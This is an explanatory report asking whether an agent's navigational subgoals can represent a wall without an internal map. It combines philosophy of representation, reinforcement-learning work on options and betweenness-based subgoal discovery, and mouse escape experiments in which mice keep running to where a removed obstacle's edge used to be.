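# Whether an agent's subgoals can represent its environment without an internal map

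## The question and the terms it turns on

Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, defines mental representations as parts of a cognitive system that stand for, or are about, other things, often things outside the system. Cognitive scientists use them to explain how people, animals and machines manage particular tasks. In navigation, the usual example is a map. An agent that stores the layout of its surroundings can work out a route before it sets off. Instead of a map, many agents store a place to head for first, such as a doorway or the end of a wall, and turn towards their real destination once they reach it. This intermediate target is a subgoal. This report is about whether a subgoal, or an ordered set of subgoals, can represent the obstacle it leads around when nothing else in the agent describes that obstacle.

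### Two rooms and three agents

An agent moves through a grid of 3 rows and 7 columns, one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. The fourth column is a wall with one doorway in the middle row, which leaves a room of nine cells on each side. The agent starts in the top left cell and has to reach the top right cell. In the sketch below, S is the start, G the goal, D the doorway and # a piece of wall.

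```
S  .  .  #  .  .  G
.  .  .  D  .  .  .
.  .  .  #  .  .  .
```

The wall lengthens the shortest route from 6 moves along the top row to 8, with one move down, six across and one up. All the shortest routes go through the doorway, and there are nine of them because the agent can step down in any of the three columns on the left and back up in any of the three on the right.

The three agents below each take one of these routes, and they differ in what they store. Each registers its own row and column and the goal's, and can tell whether a neighbouring cell is open.

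The *sensing agent* stores nothing about the rooms. It moves horizontally towards the goal's column, slides along any obstacle until it can move across again, and changes row only at the end. In this case, it moves right twice, meets the wall, slides down one cell, goes through the doorway, continues to the last column and steps up.

The *subgoal agent* steps into any open neighbouring cell that is nearer to its current target. If its only target were the goal, it could move right twice and get stuck against the wall, where every open neighbouring cell is further from the goal. The agent therefore also stores the doorway's row and column as its first target for this trip, but its memory contains no walls or grid. It reaches the doorway in four moves, switches target, and reaches the goal in four more.

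The *map agent* stores all 21 cells, 19 marked as open and 2 as wall. Before it moves, it searches this grid outward from the start, counting moves until it reaches the goal. It then follows the route it found.

The three agents look the same on a single trip but behave differently when the task changes. If someone removes the wall, the sensing agent crosses in 6 moves, while the subgoal agent still detours through where the doorway was. The map agent also detours until something corrects its grid. If the trip runs the other way, from top right to top left, the map agent searches its grid again. The subgoal agent has no entry for that trip and can get stuck against the far side of the wall.

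The subgoal agent is a toy model, but animals do something similar. Researchers at the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, found that mice escaping to a shelter remember a subgoal location and can head for it in the dark before turning toward the shelter.

The question is whether the subgoal agent represents the wall. The map agent clearly does, since two of its marks stand for wall cells and these marks make its search avoid those cells. The sensing agent could represent the wall only in a passing sensory state. The subgoal agent is harder to judge because it behaves as if it had taken the wall into account, but the only location it has stored contains no wall.

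### What the terms mean

A *subgoal* is a state that the agent aims to reach on the way to a further goal. "Aims" here means only that the agent's steering brings it closer to that state and that it changes target on arrival. A *subgoal hierarchy* is a set of subgoals ordered by which ones serve others and which must come first. With two rooms, the hierarchy is the smallest possible, a single doorway that serves the goal and comes before it. A third room beyond the second would add another doorway, and the agent would have to reach the two doorways in order.

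A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's next action in each situation, for each goal it may receive. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define a policy as a mapping from states to the probabilities of taking each available action. They also introduce *options*, which represent courses of action that last several steps. An option has a set of states where it can start, a policy to follow, and a condition for stopping. "Go to the doorway" is an option that can start in any of the nine cells on the left, steps towards the doorway, and stops there. A higher-level policy picks this option first and "go to the goal" next.

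In this set-up, the agent's next action depends on both its location and the option it is following. In the third cell of the top row, the subgoal agent steps down if its target is the doorway and does not move if its target is the goal. The subgoal is therefore an inner state that affects behaviour, which makes it at least a candidate for a representation.

Sutton and colleagues keep policies apart from models of the environment. A model gives, for every state *s*, action *a* and possible next state *s′*, the probability of the transition,

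p(s′ | s, a) = Pr{s_{t+1} = s′ | s_t = s, a_t = a},

together with the expected reward. Planning, in their usage, means using such a model to compute how much future reward each state promises, and improving the policy accordingly. The map agent's grid supplies these probabilities. For the move right from the third cell of the top row, it gives a probability of 0 for arriving in the fourth. The subgoal agent has nowhere to look that number up.

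An *explicit map* is an internal structure whose parts stand for places and connections, and which the agent uses to plan routes. It need not look like a floor plan. *Closed-loop Multi-step Planning* (2024) describes robots that explore first and then plan over a collection of linked observations, which typically records what connects to what but not exact distances. An agent without an explicit map can still have representations. Epstein's program in *Spatial Representation for Pragmatic Navigation* travels through a maze without an explicit map but learns simple facts about the maze, which she treats as spatial representations. So the lack of an explicit map does not settle whether an agent's subgoals can represent its environment.

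Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle*, the physical state or structure that represents, from what it represents. Martínez notes that the word is useful because one can talk about a vehicle before deciding what content, if any, it carries. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, asks for vehicles that are real physical particulars whose causal interactions explain behaviour. In the map agent, the vehicles are the 21 marks. In the subgoal agent, the candidates are the stored row and column, and perhaps their position before the goal in the order.

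A vehicle's *content* is how it presents the world as being, or what it directs the agent to bring about. Martínez calls the first kind indicative and the second imperative. The map agent's mark on the top cell of the fourth column is indicative, because it represents that cell as wall. The stored doorway looks imperative, because it seems to direct the agent to be in that cell next. Some representations are both, and the philosopher Ruth Millikan named these "pushmi-pullyu" representations.

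An *accuracy condition* is how the world must be for a representation to be correct. The map agent's mark is accurate if and only if there is wall in that cell. If someone removes the wall, the mark becomes wrong although nothing inside the agent has changed. Shea finds it one of the most puzzling things about content that the difference between a correct and an incorrect representation lies outside the system, yet is supposed to help explain why the system succeeds or fails. Imperative contents instead have satisfaction conditions, which the agent meets by doing what the content directs. Everyday mental states divide similarly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* describes the belief that Elvis is dead as "true" and the desire to eat the moon as "inappropriate".

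The term *implicit* causes the most confusion. In this report, something is implicit in a system if it is present there but no vehicle has it as its content. The wall is therefore not implicit if the stored doorway turns out to be about the wall, because the agent then represents the wall. If the stored doorway is only about the doorway, the wall might still be implicit in how the whole agent operates.

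AI researchers often use "implicit" more loosely. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) contrasts explicit world models, which simulate what will happen next, with implicit ones, which hold knowledge of the world in learned representations. But a learned representation is a vehicle with content, so much of what the tutorial counts as implicit would be explicit here. The same is true of the agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. According to the paper, the agent has learned an "implicit" model that lets it represent sequences of future actions and predict their relevant consequences, which would make it closer to the map agent than to the subgoal agent.

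### Dependence, inferability and representation

Inferring that an agent's subgoals represent a wall from the fact that the wall shaped them involves three separate claims, which are easy to overlook.

*Dependence* is the claim that the subgoals would have been different had the environment been different. If the doorway were in the bottom row and the subgoal agent learned the rooms afresh, its subgoal would be in the bottom row too. A *tuned subgoal* is one whose location depends on an obstacle in this way. Dependence is common, though, and can occur without representation. If people walked through these rooms every day, the floor would wear down fastest in the doorway. The wear would depend on the wall just as the subgoal does, but nobody thinks the floor represents anything.

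*Inferability* is the claim that an observer who examines the agent can work out something about its environment. Here there is a measure. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, define the sensitivity of an inner response *r* to a feature *s* of the world as

I(s; r) / H(s),

where H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature and I(s; r) is the part of that uncertainty which knowing the response removes. Suppose the doorway is equally likely to be in any of the three rows, and the agent has always learned its position correctly. An observer begins with log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of uncertainty. Reading the stored row removes all of it, so the sensitivity is 1.

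That is a perfect score for the row of the doorway, but the subgoal leaves out much else. If the bottom cell of the wall were also open, the shortest routes from top left to top right would still run through the middle row, and the same subgoal would work. An observer who reads that subgoal therefore cannot tell a wall of two cells from a wall of one. Agents that can pursue a wide range of goals reveal more about their environment, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) gives conditions under which an observer can compute an estimate of the environment from an agent's policy. The paper also says that such agents must learn a representation of their environment. In the terms used here, the computation establishes inferability, but a separate argument is needed to show that the agent has a representation.

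*Representation* means that the subgoals stand for the environment to the agent itself. Martínez uses tree rings to show that this requires more than information an onlooker could use. An onlooker can count the rings and learn the tree's age, but nothing in the tree reads them, so they represent nothing to the tree. Similarly, the sensing agent in the two rooms could record every grid cell it enters in a log file that it never opens. Anyone who read the file could find the doorway, but the agent would steer exactly as it would without the file. *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input* makes the same point about brains. A pattern of active brain cells may happen to match the layout of a group of tree trunks, but the match does not matter if no part of the brain receives information about how the cells are arranged.

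Neuroscientists have had to deal with this gap in practice. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) attack the "decoder's dictum", the assumption that if a researcher can decode information from brain activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents that information. A decoder can pick up information that the brain does not use. In one of their examples, most cells in the visual area MT+ encode the direction of motion, and fewer than half of the neurons in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion, yet decoders applied to brain scans recover direction more reliably from the primary visual cortex.

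The subgoal agent has a stronger claim to represent its environment than the tree or the log file, because it uses what it stores. Pohl and colleagues call this functionality and recommend testing it by intervention. The stored doorway passes this test, since if we change its row from 2 to 3, the agent heads for the bottom cell of the wall and stops one cell short of it.

The dispute is over what kind of job the entry must do to count as a representation. The agent uses the entry as a target, and no process in it uses the entry to conclude that the rest of the column is solid. The philosopher William Ramsey's "job-description challenge" is to explain what makes an inner state function as a representation at all. *Predictive processing and the representation wars* reports his view that states which merely covary with their causes fail this challenge. If he is right, a subgoal needs more than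 tuning to count as a representation, and theories of content differ on what more it needs.

Two more objections apply specifically to subgoals. The first is that an agent either reaches a subgoal or fails to reach it, so the subgoal itself can't be accurate or inaccurate. The second is that nobody can say whether a subgoal represents the wall, the doorway, the fact that the direct route is blocked, or just the next cell to move to. Both objections matter because Shea requires any good theory of content to account for misrepresentation and to deliver reasonably determinate contents.

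## How obstacles shape an agent's subgoals

The subgoal agent crosses the two rooms because its memory holds the doorway's row and column. A programmer could have entered those numbers, but since at least 2001 researchers have also built agents that find such subgoals on their own. With these methods, a wall can determine a subgoal's location even if the agent keeps no record of the wall.

### Options within options

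The usual building block is the option, such as "go to the doorway". An option's stopping condition, which Sutton and colleagues write as β, gives the probability that the option stops in each state. The condition can also end an option that has gone wrong. For example, a robot's option for docking with its battery charger might stop when the robot has docked or when it loses sight of the charger.

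An option's policy can select other options as well as single moves, so options can form a hierarchy. *Divide and Conquer* (Diuk, Schapiro and colleagues, 2013) uses the journey to work as an example. The option for getting to work calls an option for walking to the station, which calls others that guide the walking, and so on down to elementary motor commands.

The definition of an option leaves open where it should stop. "Go to the bottom left corner" is a valid option, but it takes the agent out of its way on most trips. In *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014) simulated how the choice of stopping point affects learning. Their agents learned by trial and error to get from a start to a goal in a grid of four rooms. Compared with an agent that had no options, an agent with ready-made options for reaching the doorways found the shortest path much sooner, while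 one with options for reaching the corners learned much more slowly.

An agent can learn to reach a subgoal by treating arrival there as a success in itself. It then needs two prediction errors (gaps between expected and actual reward), one for the subtask and one for the whole task. Diuk and colleagues looked for both in the brains of 28 people playing a gambling game. Players chose one of two casinos and then played two of its slot machines, trying to reach a target number of points. When the second machine stopped, they learned at the same moment how many points it had awarded and whether they had won at the casino. Activity in the ventral striatum, a brain region linked with reward, correlated with both errors, which the game kept uncorrelated with each other. People therefore seem able to learn on two levels at once, though the game had no walls or similar obstacles.

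### What successful runs have in common

McGovern and Barto proposed in 2001 that an agent could find subgoals by comparing its successful runs with its failed ones. The candidate subgoals are states that are common in the successful runs and absent from the failed ones.

Suppose an agent starts in the top left cell, moves at random and gives up after 30 moves. Every run that reaches the top right cell passes through the doorway, the only way across. Many of the failed runs never leave the left room. The agent can therefore distinguish the doorway from the cells on the left by tallying the cells it visits, without recording which cells are next to each other.

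The wall affects this tally without appearing in it. It blocks every run that would have crossed the fourth column anywhere but the doorway, so all the successful runs pass through the doorway. If the doorway had been in the bottom row, the successful runs would have shared that cell instead, and the subgoal would have been there.

The tally does not completely single out the doorway. The goal is in every successful run and in no failed one, so the programmer has to exclude it. The cell just beyond the doorway scores at least as well as the doorway, because every successful run includes both and a run can reach that cell only through the doorway. If the wall had two doorways, some successful runs would use one and some the other, so neither would be common to all of them.

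*Skill characterization based on betweenness* (Şimşek and Barto, 2008) raises two further problems. The agent has to complete the task at least once before it can compare anything, and it typically needs many more successes. It also misses bottlenecks that are not on the way to its goal. If a second doorway led from the left room into a storeroom, the agent would never make that doorway a subgoal, however useful it might be on other trips.

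### How many shortest routes pass through a state

Şimşek and Barto's own method covers trips between all pairs of states. They start from an interaction graph, which has a point for each state and a link for each move that can take the agent from one state to another. They then score each state *v* by

Σ (σ_st(v) / σ_st) · w_st,

where the sum runs over all starts *s* and destinations *t* other than *v*. Here σ_st is the number of shortest routes from *s* to *t*, σ_st(v) is the number of those that pass through *v*, and w_st is the weight given to that trip. If all trips have the same weight, the score is a standard measure of centrality in networks known as *betweenness*.

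The 18 open cells other than the doorway form 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 pairs. Of these, 9 × 9 = 81 have one cell in each room, and every route between those cells goes through the doorway. Shortest routes within a room never go through it, so the doorway lies on the shortest routes for 81 of the 153 pairs, or 53%.

Şimşek and Barto make a state a subgoal if it scores higher than the states one move away. In the two rooms, this rule picks the cells on either side of the doorway. The cell on the left lies on every route from the other eight cells in its room to the doorway and the nine cells beyond. These routes connect 80 pairs of cells. Trips within the left room add the equivalent of 5 more pairs, for a total of 85, or 56%. In Şimşek and Barto's own two-room grid, the states on each side of the doorway also scored slightly higher than the doorway. The subgoal agent still crosses in 8 moves if it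 aims for the cell just beyond the doorway.

The table below shows what happens to these scores when someone changes the wall.

| Layout | Where the score peaks | Score at the peak | Score of the third cell in the middle row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway in the middle row | Both cells beside the doorway | 56% | 56% |
| Doorway in the bottom row | Both cells beside the new doorway | 53% | 23% |
| No wall | Centre of the grid | 28% | 25% |

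Moving the doorway moves the peaks with it. Removing the wall halves the peak score but still leaves a peak in the centre of the grid, where the doorway was, because many routes across an empty room pass near the middle. A subgoal in that cell is therefore weak evidence of a wall, and it is better to test whether the subgoal would move if the wall did.

An obstacle can have this effect without blocking the agent's path. Şimşek and Barto also tested a grid where the agent could step on every square, but the penalty for leaving a dark square was 100 times the penalty for leaving a light one. The score peaked at the gaps in the dark areas, as it does around doorways. Methods that divide the graph into well-connected clusters miss these gaps, because the dark squares are still linked to their neighbours.

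Şimşek and Barto tested the resulting subgoals by giving an agent 100 tasks with randomly chosen goals in the two-room grid. The agent learned far faster with options for reaching the high-scoring cells than with single moves alone. Options for reaching randomly chosen cells helped much less, if at all.

To calculate betweenness directly, the agent needs the whole interaction graph and has to work out routes on it, so it has an explicit map while it is learning. Once it has picked its subgoals, it can delete the graph and keep a few coordinates, which would leave it much like the subgoal agent.

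An agent may not need the whole graph even while learning. In another of Şimşek and Barto's tests, an agent took 40,000 random steps and built a small graph from each batch of 1,000. A state became a subgoal if it appeared on at least ten of these graphs and was a local peak on at least a fifth of those it appeared on. The agent could discard each small graph once it had noted the peaks. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, suggest a simpler method, in which an agent remembers how often it passes through each state. If it takes good routes on a representative mix of trips, these counts should approximate betweenness.

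### Which subgoals people choose

Solway and colleagues asked what the best possible hierarchy is and whether people find it. They consider an agent that faces many different trips in the same environment, in an unpredictable order. The best hierarchy lets the agent discover the right behaviour in the fewest attempts on average, as measured by the geometric mean.

Doorways score well on this measure because many trips can use the same option. Without options, an agent in the left room has to learn a move for every combination of nine cells and nine goals on the right, or 81 moves. With a "go to the doorway" option, it learns nine moves and reuses them for all nine goals, though it still has to learn to choose that option. Solway and colleagues prove that the best hierarchy also gives the shortest description of the agent's behaviour.

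In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues study how to find the smallest set of options that keeps planning within a fixed number of passes, a problem related to finding the best hierarchy. They prove that this is NP-hard even when the outcome of every move is certain, so no known method solves all cases efficiently. Solway and colleagues claim only that people end up with something close to the best hierarchy, not that they calculate it.

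In one experiment, 40 people learned a virtual town of ten locations without seeing a map. They spent 40 to 55 minutes practising naming each location's three neighbours, then chose a site for a bus stop that they could jump to from anywhere during later deliveries. The town had two clusters joined at a bottleneck, a single link with one location at each end. After an adjustment for chance, participants made these two locations their first choice 4.4 times as often as the others. All ten locations had the same number of neighbours and came up about equally often in training, so neither factor explains the preference.

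The next two experiments dropped the bus stop and used a town of 19 locations with a single bottleneck. Ten people had to mark the locations on the shortest route between two points, in any order, and they tended to mark the bottleneck first. Another 21 people judged whether a given location was on the shortest route. They answered faster when the location was the bottleneck, whether the right answer was yes or no.

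The fourth experiment used the Tower of Hanoi instead of a navigation task. Thirty-five people solved versions of this puzzle, which involves moving disks between three posts without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The best hierarchy divides the puzzle into three regions, one for each position of the largest disk. Some of the problems had two equally short solutions, one that crossed one boundary between regions and one that crossed two. Seventeen people mostly chose the solution with one crossing, and seven mostly chose the solution with two.

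These results fit several theories, because most theories choose the same subgoals when a town has an obvious bottleneck. Correa and colleagues therefore tested people on less obvious layouts. On their account, people choose subgoals that keep planning cheap without making the route much longer. They define the value of planning from a state *s* to a subgoal *z* as

R_Alg(s, z) = Σ P_Alg(π, t | s, z) · [R(π) − t],

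where the sum runs over every plan π and running time *t* that the person's search method might produce. R(π) is minus the number of states in the plan, so longer routes and longer searches both count against a subgoal. The best set of subgoals has the highest total value, averaged over all the trips a person might have to make. One of their examples is someone who goes from work to the post office by way of a familiar café. The route may be longer, but it takes less working out.

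The online experiment used 30 layouts of eight locations each, and the analysis included the 806 of 952 participants who navigated efficiently enough. The locations appeared in a circle in random order, so distance on the screen did not indicate distance in the layout. After 30 longer trips mixed with short ones, participants were asked which location they would visit on the way from one place to another, then which they would set as a subgoal, and finally which they would choose for instant teleportation.

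Participants' answers matched this account better than they matched two rival theories of the best subgoals, including Solway and colleagues'. Betweenness matched the answers best, and Correa and colleagues treat it as a shortcut to much the same result. The subgoals participants named were only modestly linked to the routes they had taken. When several routes were equally short, 75.4% of the routes participants chose passed through the subgoal they later named, compared with 70.5% expected by chance.

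People agreed less in their answers to the teleportation question than to the other questions, with a correlation of 0.37 against 0.71 for the direct question about subgoals. This matters for Solway and colleagues' first experiment, because a bus stop that people can jump to from anywhere is a kind of teleportation. The comparison is a little unfair, since Correa and colleagues asked about teleportation only once but asked the other questions for each of ten trips.

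The two studies are good evidence that people put subgoals at bottlenecks, but they don't show that people can do so without a map. Some participants in Solway and colleagues' first experiment could draw the whole town perfectly afterwards, and Correa and colleagues periodically showed their participants every connection. Researchers can better distinguish a stored subgoal from a stored map by removing an obstacle after an animal has learned to get round it, as they have done with mice.

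### Where the tuning comes from

The subgoal agent could have acquired its entry in several ways, and it would make the same trip in each case. A designer could have looked at the rooms and written the entry in, as Solway and colleagues did when they gave their simulated agent its doorway options. The agent could have learned the entry from its own runs. Or it could have had a grid like the map agent's, calculated betweenness and kept only the result.

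Evolution could also shape an agent's subgoals. If agents inherited their first target with small random changes, and only those that reached the goal left offspring, then after enough generations most would be born with the doorway's coordinates as their first target, without any learning.

In each of these cases, the subgoal counts as tuned because it would have been elsewhere if the doorway had been elsewhere. The cases differ in how quickly the subgoal responds to a change. If the doorway moves to the bottom row, an agent that plans can move its subgoal as soon as it corrects its grid. An agent that learns needs new runs, a lineage that inherits its targets needs new generations, and a subgoal written by a designer stays wrong until the designer edits it.

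An entry could also match the doorway by chance. It would guide the agent just as well, but it would not be a tuned subgoal, because it would have been the same wherever the doorway was. Theories of content disagree about how much this difference matters. Some hold that an inner state's content depends partly on its history of evolution or learning, while others look mainly at what the state does in the agent now. An entry written by a designer raises a different problem, because one could argue that only the designer knew about the wall.

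### When subgoals stop following obstacles

A subgoal can be useful even when there are no obstacles. Correa and colleagues simulated a single trip across an empty grid and added a subgoal at the halfway point. The subgoal reduced the work for two standard search methods that guarantee the shortest route, but increased it for a random walk, which often reaches the goal without passing through the halfway point. Where a subgoal should go therefore depends on how the agent searches as well as on the obstacles.

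Solway and colleagues met a related problem in their four-room grid. Their calculation sometimes picked out a spot near the centre of a room as well as the doorways. They traced this to their method of choosing among equally short routes, which happened to concentrate the routes on a few squares, so they selected routes that were spread more evenly. An agent that always took the same route across an open room could acquire a subgoal for the same reason, and an observer could easily mistake that subgoal for a sign of an obstacle.

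When a layout changes, an agent can keep subgoals that no longer fit it. Suppose Şimşek and Barto's agent spends 40 batches of 1,000 steps each in the two rooms with the doorway in the middle. The cell to the left of the doorway is a peak on all 40 graphs. If the doorway then moves to the bottom row, that cell stops being a peak, but it remains a subgoal as long as it has been a peak on at least a fifth of all the graphs so far. The agent would therefore keep a subgoal in front of a solid wall for another 160 batches, or 160,000 steps. An agent that gave more weight to recent batches would drop the subgoal sooner, but it would also be quicker to drop a subgoal at a doorway that was only temporarily closed.

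Subgoals can also fit one set of tasks too closely. The weights w_st in the formula for betweenness determine which trips count. In tic-tac-toe, Şimşek and Barto used them to count only sequences of play that ended in a win for the agent. The highest-scoring position was one from which the agent could set up a fork, a move that creates two threats at once. In the two rooms, an agent that only ever travelled between cells on the left would give every trip across the wall a weight of zero. The doorway's score would then fall from 53% to zero, even though the wall had not changed.

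*Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency* (2018) reports that slightly different formulations of the objective may produce radically different hierarchies, and describes this as a consistent finding in the field. Two agents with slightly different objectives could therefore learn different subgoals in the same building, even if both sets are adapted to its walls.

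## What mice remember when an obstacle is taken away

Real animals also keep subgoals after their obstacles are removed. Shamash, Olesen and colleagues (2021), in *Mice learn multi-step routes by memorizing subgoal locations*, studied mice on a raised circular platform 92 cm across, with a shelter on one side and a wall 50 cm long across the middle. When a mouse wandered to the far side, a loud crash frightened it into running for the shelter, with the wall in its way.

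At first, the mice ran towards the shelter and used their senses to get round the wall when they met it. Within 20 minutes, they were running first to one end of the wall and then to the shelter. When the researchers took the wall away, the mice still ran to where its end had been. The subgoal agent does the same when someone removes the wall between its two rooms. The experiments provide evidence about what kind of memory produces these runs, but whether the runs are errors of representation is a further question.

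### Ruling out sight and habit

Even when they could not see the wall, in complete darkness, mice that had spent 20 minutes with it in the light, including three escapes, ran to its edge significantly more often than mice on an open platform. Mice that had spent only 10 minutes in the light, or had explored only in the dark, did not.

Shamash and colleagues found that, after the wall was removed and before the next crash, every mouse walked through the space where the wall had stood. Even so, the escapes did not shift significantly towards the shelter over time or with repeated escapes. Most mice made no more than three escapes, however, so a slow shift could have gone unnoticed.

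A mouse might also have stored a movement, such as "turn left by this much and run", rather than a place. To test this, the researchers matched each escape to the earlier run with the most similar turn and checked whether both were aimed at the same spot. The earlier run predicted the escape almost perfectly in an arena with narrow corridors (R² = 0.97) but not on the open platform (R² = 0.0009), so the mice on the platform were heading for a location rather than repeating a turn.

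Fear might have left the mice too little time to work out a better route. According to *Navigating to safety by memorising subgoals* (Cashin-Garbutt, 2021), the team tested this idea with a less urgent task, in which mice crossed a platform of the same shape to reach food. The mice still ran to where the obstacle's edges had been.

*Protocol to Study Spatial Subgoal Learning Using Escape Behavior in Mice* (Shamash and Branco, 2022) describes these mice as having a hierarchy of goals, with the shelter as the ultimate goal and the two ends of the obstacle as subgoals. The paper tells other laboratories to expect 40% to 60% of escapes to aim for where the obstacle's edge used to be. The rest go more or less straight to the shelter, so the stored subgoal influences a mouse's route but doesn't determine it.

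### The runs that create a subgoal

While exploring, mice sometimes dash to the end of the wall even when nothing has frightened them. In the 2021 experiments, mice that made these practice runs were more likely to use the subgoal later. In *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process*, Shamash, Lee and colleagues (2023) interrupted the runs to test whether they cause mice to learn the subgoal.

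The researchers made cells in the right premotor cortex, a brain area involved in movement, sensitive to light. They then drew a virtual trip wire between the threat area and the left end of the wall. When a mouse crossed it while running towards that end, a two-second burst of laser light made the mouse stop and turn left. The mouse could still reach that end in other ways, such as by walking along the wall.

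The researchers let the mice explore for 20 minutes, then removed the wall before frightening them for the first time, so no mouse had ever fled around the wall. They scored each escape by its direction, with 0 for straight at the shelter and 1 for straight at the edge. They counted scores above 0.65 as edge runs because 95% of escapes on an open platform fall below that threshold. Each group had eight mice.

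| What the laser interrupted during exploration | Escapes on the left side | Share aimed at the missing edge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 | 42% |
| Runs from the threat area to the edge | 23 | 13% |
| The same runs, but only after the first two crossings | 23 | 65% |
| Runs from the edge to the shelter | 23 | 55% |
| Runs to the edge from the threat zone, but not from the area beside it | 19 | 63% |

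Interrupting the runs to the edge cut edge-directed escapes from 42% to 13%, a rate not significantly higher than on an open platform. These mice had explored the wall, its edge and the rest of the platform as much as the uninterrupted mice, so exploring alone was probably not enough to learn the subgoal.

That comparison alone is weak evidence, since it rests on about 11 escapes against 3, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.03. The other groups make it more convincing. For instance, mice that crossed the trip wire twice before the laser came on aimed for the edge in 65% of escapes, although they then had the same interruptions. This is evidence against the possibility that the laser taught the mice to avoid the edge without affecting what they knew. The laser therefore does not suppress a subgoal that a mouse has already learned, and one or two practice runs seem to be enough to learn it.

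Mice learned the subgoal even when their runs did not bring them quickly to the shelter, so learning did not depend on a quick arrival rewarding the whole sequence. In the group that could reach the edge but not run on from it, mice took a median of 29 seconds to get from the edge to the shelter, compared with 2.5 seconds without the laser. Learning did require a shelter, since mice that explored the wall with no shelter on the platform did not learn to run to its edge.

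### Where the mouse starts from

Shamash and colleagues also looked for the mouse's equivalent of an option's starting states. If a mouse had learned to repeat a successful run, it should use the subgoal mostly near places where it had started such runs. If it used its position on the platform to decide, its earlier starting points should matter less.

In one test, the last group in the table, mice could practise running to the edge only from beside the threat zone, but when frightened inside the zone they ran to the edge in 63% of escapes. In another group, the crash came when the mice were in front of the wall's old position, nearer the shelter, and they ran straight to the shelter.

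The researchers then pooled 207 escapes from 40 sessions. Closeness to earlier practice runs did not significantly predict whether a mouse would head for the edge (pseudo-R² = 0.086, p = 0.5), and the trend was opposite to the one expected. Distance from the wall's old position did predict it (pseudo-R² = 0.28), as did distance from the line through the middle of the platform (pseudo-R² = 0.26). Pseudo-R² values between 0.2 and 0.4 indicate an excellent fit. A model with both distances did better than a model with either alone, which suggests that the mice used their position in two dimensions.

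This counts against the idea that the mouse is following a habit triggered only in places where it has practised it. It is weaker evidence that the mouse remembers the wall, because distance from the shelter also predicted the choice, and on this platform a mouse far from the wall's old position is usually far from the shelter too. The subgoal agent already registers its row and column, so it could follow a rule such as "use the subgoal when starting from the back of the room" without storing anything about the wall.

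Shamash and colleagues offer three explanations of their own. A mouse at the back loses little by going via the edge, because that route is almost as short as the direct one. It may also be too far away to rely on what it can see near the shelter. Or it may divide the platform into regions and learn one action for each.

### Which simulated agents keep the detour

To narrow down the kind of memory involved, the researchers put several reinforcement-learning agents in a grid modelled on the platform. Each agent explored with the wall in place, including practice runs like those of the mice, until it had learned a route to the shelter. The researchers then removed the wall, and the test began once the agent had wandered from the shelter into the threat zone.

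The simplest agent used *Q-learning*. It stores an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each cell. It has 944 of these estimates and adjusts them a little at a time. It has no record of which cells are connected.

A second agent stored connections between cells and searched them for a route, as the map agent does. One version corrected its map as soon as it found a change, and the other used its last 15 observations of each connection to decide whether a barrier was there.

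The third kind used a *successor representation*, which records where the agent tends to end up after each action. A separate record says which states are rewarding. The agent combines the two to get the value of taking action *a* in state *s*:

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) · R(s′).

Here M(s, a, s′) is the number of future visits to state *s′* that the agent expects, with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the reward in that state. The sum runs over all states.

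The two rooms show how this can preserve a detour. Suppose a visit *k* moves ahead counts as 0.9^k, the reward at the goal is 1, and trips end there. In the third cell of the top row, an agent that steps down can reach the goal in 6 moves, so that action is worth 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. If it tries to move right, it hits the wall and wastes a move, so that action is worth 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. With the wall gone, moving right would be worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. But the stored value stays at 0.48 until the agent has crossed the gap and updated its records, so the agent keeps stepping down. If the reward moves instead, the agent can change R at once, although M still reflects the routes it took before. The wall affects many of the numbers in M, but no number is reserved for marking it.

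On the simulated platform, the agents that used Q-learning, the successor representation or a slowly updating map all kept taking the old detour. The agent whose map updated immediately took the new direct route 94% of the time. The agents' behavior depended on how fast they updated, and the agent with a slowly updating map kept to the detour as readily as those without an explicit map.

### Matching the other experiments

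The simulated agents reproduced the other results less well. Mice that had explored the platform with a wall but no shelter later ran directly to a shelter. The fast map agent did this in 92% of simulations. The successor-representation agent and the slow map agent headed for the edge, and the Q-learning agent did not escape at all, because it had received no reward to learn from. No single agent therefore behaved like the mice in both experiments. Shamash and colleagues matched the mice's behavior by combining two systems, a slow learner that acts when it has a valuable action stored and a fast one that takes over when it does not.

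When the trip wire blocked every run from the threat area to the edge, the Q-learning agent learned a winding route around both the trip wire and the wall. The mice never adopted this route. The successor-representation agent usually found no route, because it valued actions by how often they had led to the shelter during exploration, and without its practice runs it had too few successes to learn from. It would then switch to the fast system and run directly to the shelter, as the mice did.

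When the trip wire blocked only some of the runs, all the slow agents again took winding routes in most simulations, while the mice ran straight to the edge. The researchers then built a Q-learning agent that divided the platform into regions and learned the value of moving from one region to the next. It ran to the edge in 94% of simulations, because what it learned in one cell applied throughout that region. It needed about 1,500 training steps, compared with 30,000 for ordinary Q-learning with the same practice runs.

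The final agent, which learned slowly over regions, made practice runs and had a fast backup, reproduced the general pattern of all four experiments. This success counts for less because the researchers added these features after seeing which results the simpler agents missed, and they assumed that the backup would take over when the slow system failed often. The simulations show that such an agent could produce the behaviour, but they do not rule out other kinds of agent.

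Shamash and colleagues conclude that mice fit subgoals into a "hierarchical cognitive map". This need not be an explicit map as defined here. The region-based agent uses space to define its states and actions, but they point out that it does not have to search a map to find its route. They add that the fast backup could be just an instinct to run towards a recently visited shelter. If so, no part of the agent would consult a map of the wall.

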